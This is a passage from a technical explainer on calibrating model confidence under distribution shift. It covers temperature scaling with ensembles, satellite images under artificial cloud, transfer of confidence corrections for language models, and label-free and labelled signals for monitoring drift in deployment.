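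Both results follow from the underconfidence of averaged models. Suppose an ensemble is 80% accurate on familiar data and 70% accurate on shifted data. With pool-then-calibrate, its average confidence is 80%. If you calibrate the members instead, averaging might lower it to 72%. If neither figure changes under shift, the gaps are as follows:

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature after averaging | 0 points | 10 points too high |
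| Temperature before averaging | 8 points too low | 2 points too high |

Adding texture images often made the ensembles worse, especially on data similar to the training data, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best results overall, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

Pool-then-calibrate often yields a temperature below 1, which requires particular care under shift. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted a temperature for each disease in chest X-ray classifiers on one collection, CheXpert, and used it on another, MIMIC-CXR. The ECE changed little and in no consistent direction, but because the fitted temperatures were below 1, the classifiers became more confident in their wrong predictions.

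There is another reason to calibrate first if the members are of different kinds. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a standard model with a "robust" one, trained to rely less on clues that may disappear, such as the background of a photograph. They scaled each on familiar data, so that its average confidence matched its accuracy, and averaged the two. Over 11 natural shifts, the accuracies were:

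| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average after calibration | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Without the calibration step, an overconfident member can dominate the average. Across the study's 14 datasets, including three with artificial shifts, calibrating the members before averaging raised accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. On the artificial shifts, where a misleading clue pointed to the wrong class, the ensemble was less accurate than the robust model alone.

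This is evidence about accuracy, since the study didn't measure the ensemble's calibration. The ensemble's members did not stay calibrated under shift. After scaling, the standard model's average ECE was 1.6% on familiar data but 11.3% under shift, and the robust model's was 2.3% and 6.8%. Scaling helped in some cases and hurt in others. For animals photographed by cameras in new places, it lowered the standard model's ECE from 19.5% to 3.2%. For portraits of people wearing hats, after training on portraits without hats, it raised the robust model's ECE from 2.7% to 14.0%.

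### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (August 2026) reported a test in which neither temperature scaling nor ensembles restored calibration. They used 16 image models, of which eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one had random filters and no pretraining. They froze each model and trained only a linear classifier on its output features, for four classification datasets. They fitted temperatures on 400 clear images per dataset, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

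On clear images, both groups of pretrained models had an average ECE below 0.04. Under cloud, the average ECE was:

| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pretraining, level 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Photograph pretraining, level 3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Satellite pretraining, level 5 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Photograph pretraining, level 5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

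For the satellite models at level 3, temperature scaling changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403. Almost all the models were overconfident. Their average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34%, so a temperature fitted on clear images could not correct their confidence. At level 5, their average accuracy was 15%.

The ensembles did worse on the satellite data than in the 2019 comparison, where Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks. Lehmann and colleagues trained only five linear classifiers, all on the same frozen features. If cloud gives an image of a forest the features of a lake, all five classifiers label it a lake. Fine-tuning only the last layers of a shallow ensemble can fail for the same reason. The satellite results are therefore weak evidence against ensembles of separate networks.

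Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. This is the same trade-off as with the texture images.

Pretraining still seems to have helped, because the model with random filters had an ECE of 0.65 at cloud level 3, higher than any other model. But models pretrained on satellite images were worse calibrated under shift than those pretrained on photographs, for every corruption and level. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the kind of image may not be the cause.

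The 16 models' ranking by ECE on clear images was also almost unrelated to their ranking at cloud level 3 (correlation 0.07). Choosing a model for cloudy conditions therefore requires comparing the models on cloudy images.

### Language models on new questions

People ask language models questions from many fields, so a correction fitted on one set of questions is soon applied to others. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset and says it performs poorly on others. Recent tests of more elaborate corrections are somewhat more encouraging.

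*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) learned a correction from the uncertainty scores and correct answers for one set of factual questions and applied it to another, using TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA. On average, the correction reduced the ECE of the original scores by 13.9 percentage points, while a competing method reduced it by 10.3. Corrections transferred fairly well between TriviaQA and SciQ, but poorly to and from PopQA. Fitting the correction on the same question set as the test worked better than transferring it from another set.

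For ECE to fall by 13.9 points, it must have averaged at least that much originally. Much of the improvement may therefore come from removing overconfidence common to all the question sets, which is easier than matching confidence to accuracy on each set.

Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. Ma and colleagues tested this with five open models of up to about eight billion parameters on three sets of mathematical questions. Whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression transferred depended on the pair of models and datasets. This may be because an easy dataset contains few wrong answers, so it provides little information about how to correct low scores, while a hard dataset covers more of the score range.

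A correction learned from less similar questions sometimes works better. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) corrected the confidence that models express in words. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, a correction learned from the reading-comprehension set SQuAD 2.0 reduced a score called faithfulness divergence by 0.36, while one learned from MMLU itself reduced it by only 0.11. The reduction from the MMLU correction varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

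Other researchers train the confidence estimate instead of correcting it afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematical problems to give a confidence estimate before and after their reasoning. It tested them on science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). On GPQA and TriviaQA, the models of both sizes had a lower ECE than the strongest model with a single confidence estimate, but some miscalibration remained.

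The language model itself can also change. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model to estimate confidence and reused it at other stages of the language model's training. Over six such transfers, the ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. The same estimator also improved calibration at all three stages tested for models trained by a second method. For models trained by a third method, it helped at an early stage, but the results became less consistent later. A provider who updates a model should therefore check calibration again, even if the questions stay the same.

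### Signs to monitor in use

You can track the distribution of outputs without labels. With B uniform-mass bins, each bin should receive about 1/B of the new cases if the distribution hasn't changed. At the clinic, the share of patients with an output of 0.8 fell from 50% to 26%, a drop that would be noticeable after about 50 patients.

Average or median confidence is less informative. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 video questions, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with six. With all the frames, it was well calibrated (an ECE of 0.018). With six, its median confidence was still 0.9, but its coverage, the share of questions it answered with enough confidence to pass a fixed threshold, fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The error rate among those answers stayed at about 9%. The threshold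 therefore still controlled the error rate here, and the drop in coverage was a usable warning, although Ortiz treats the result as a failure of the model's confidence.

You can compare the network's internal features for new inputs with those for the calibration examples, for instance by measuring the distance to the nearest one. A large change is a reason to collect labels, but a small one doesn't show that the model is still calibrated. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the satellite models' features changed less under corruption than the other models' did, but their calibration worsened more.

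If disagreement between ensemble members rises over time, the inputs may have become less like the training data. Members that share most of their layers can keep agreeing despite the change.

Only labels can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so it helps to label a few random cases each week and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, as for the Kuiper measure. For a calibrated model, the total stays near zero. After 200 cases with a confidence of 0.8, its standard deviation is 5.7. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the expected total is −20, or 3.5 standard deviations below zero. Since frequent checks produce more false alarms, an alarm at two standard deviations would be too sensitive. Low predictions, high predictions and important groups should each have a separate total.

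If one of these signs points to a shift, having a person review only the least confident cases may not be enough. In the satellite tests, leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit disappeared as the corruption grew stronger. Until you have refitted the correction and tested it on new labels, people should also review cases where the model is confident.
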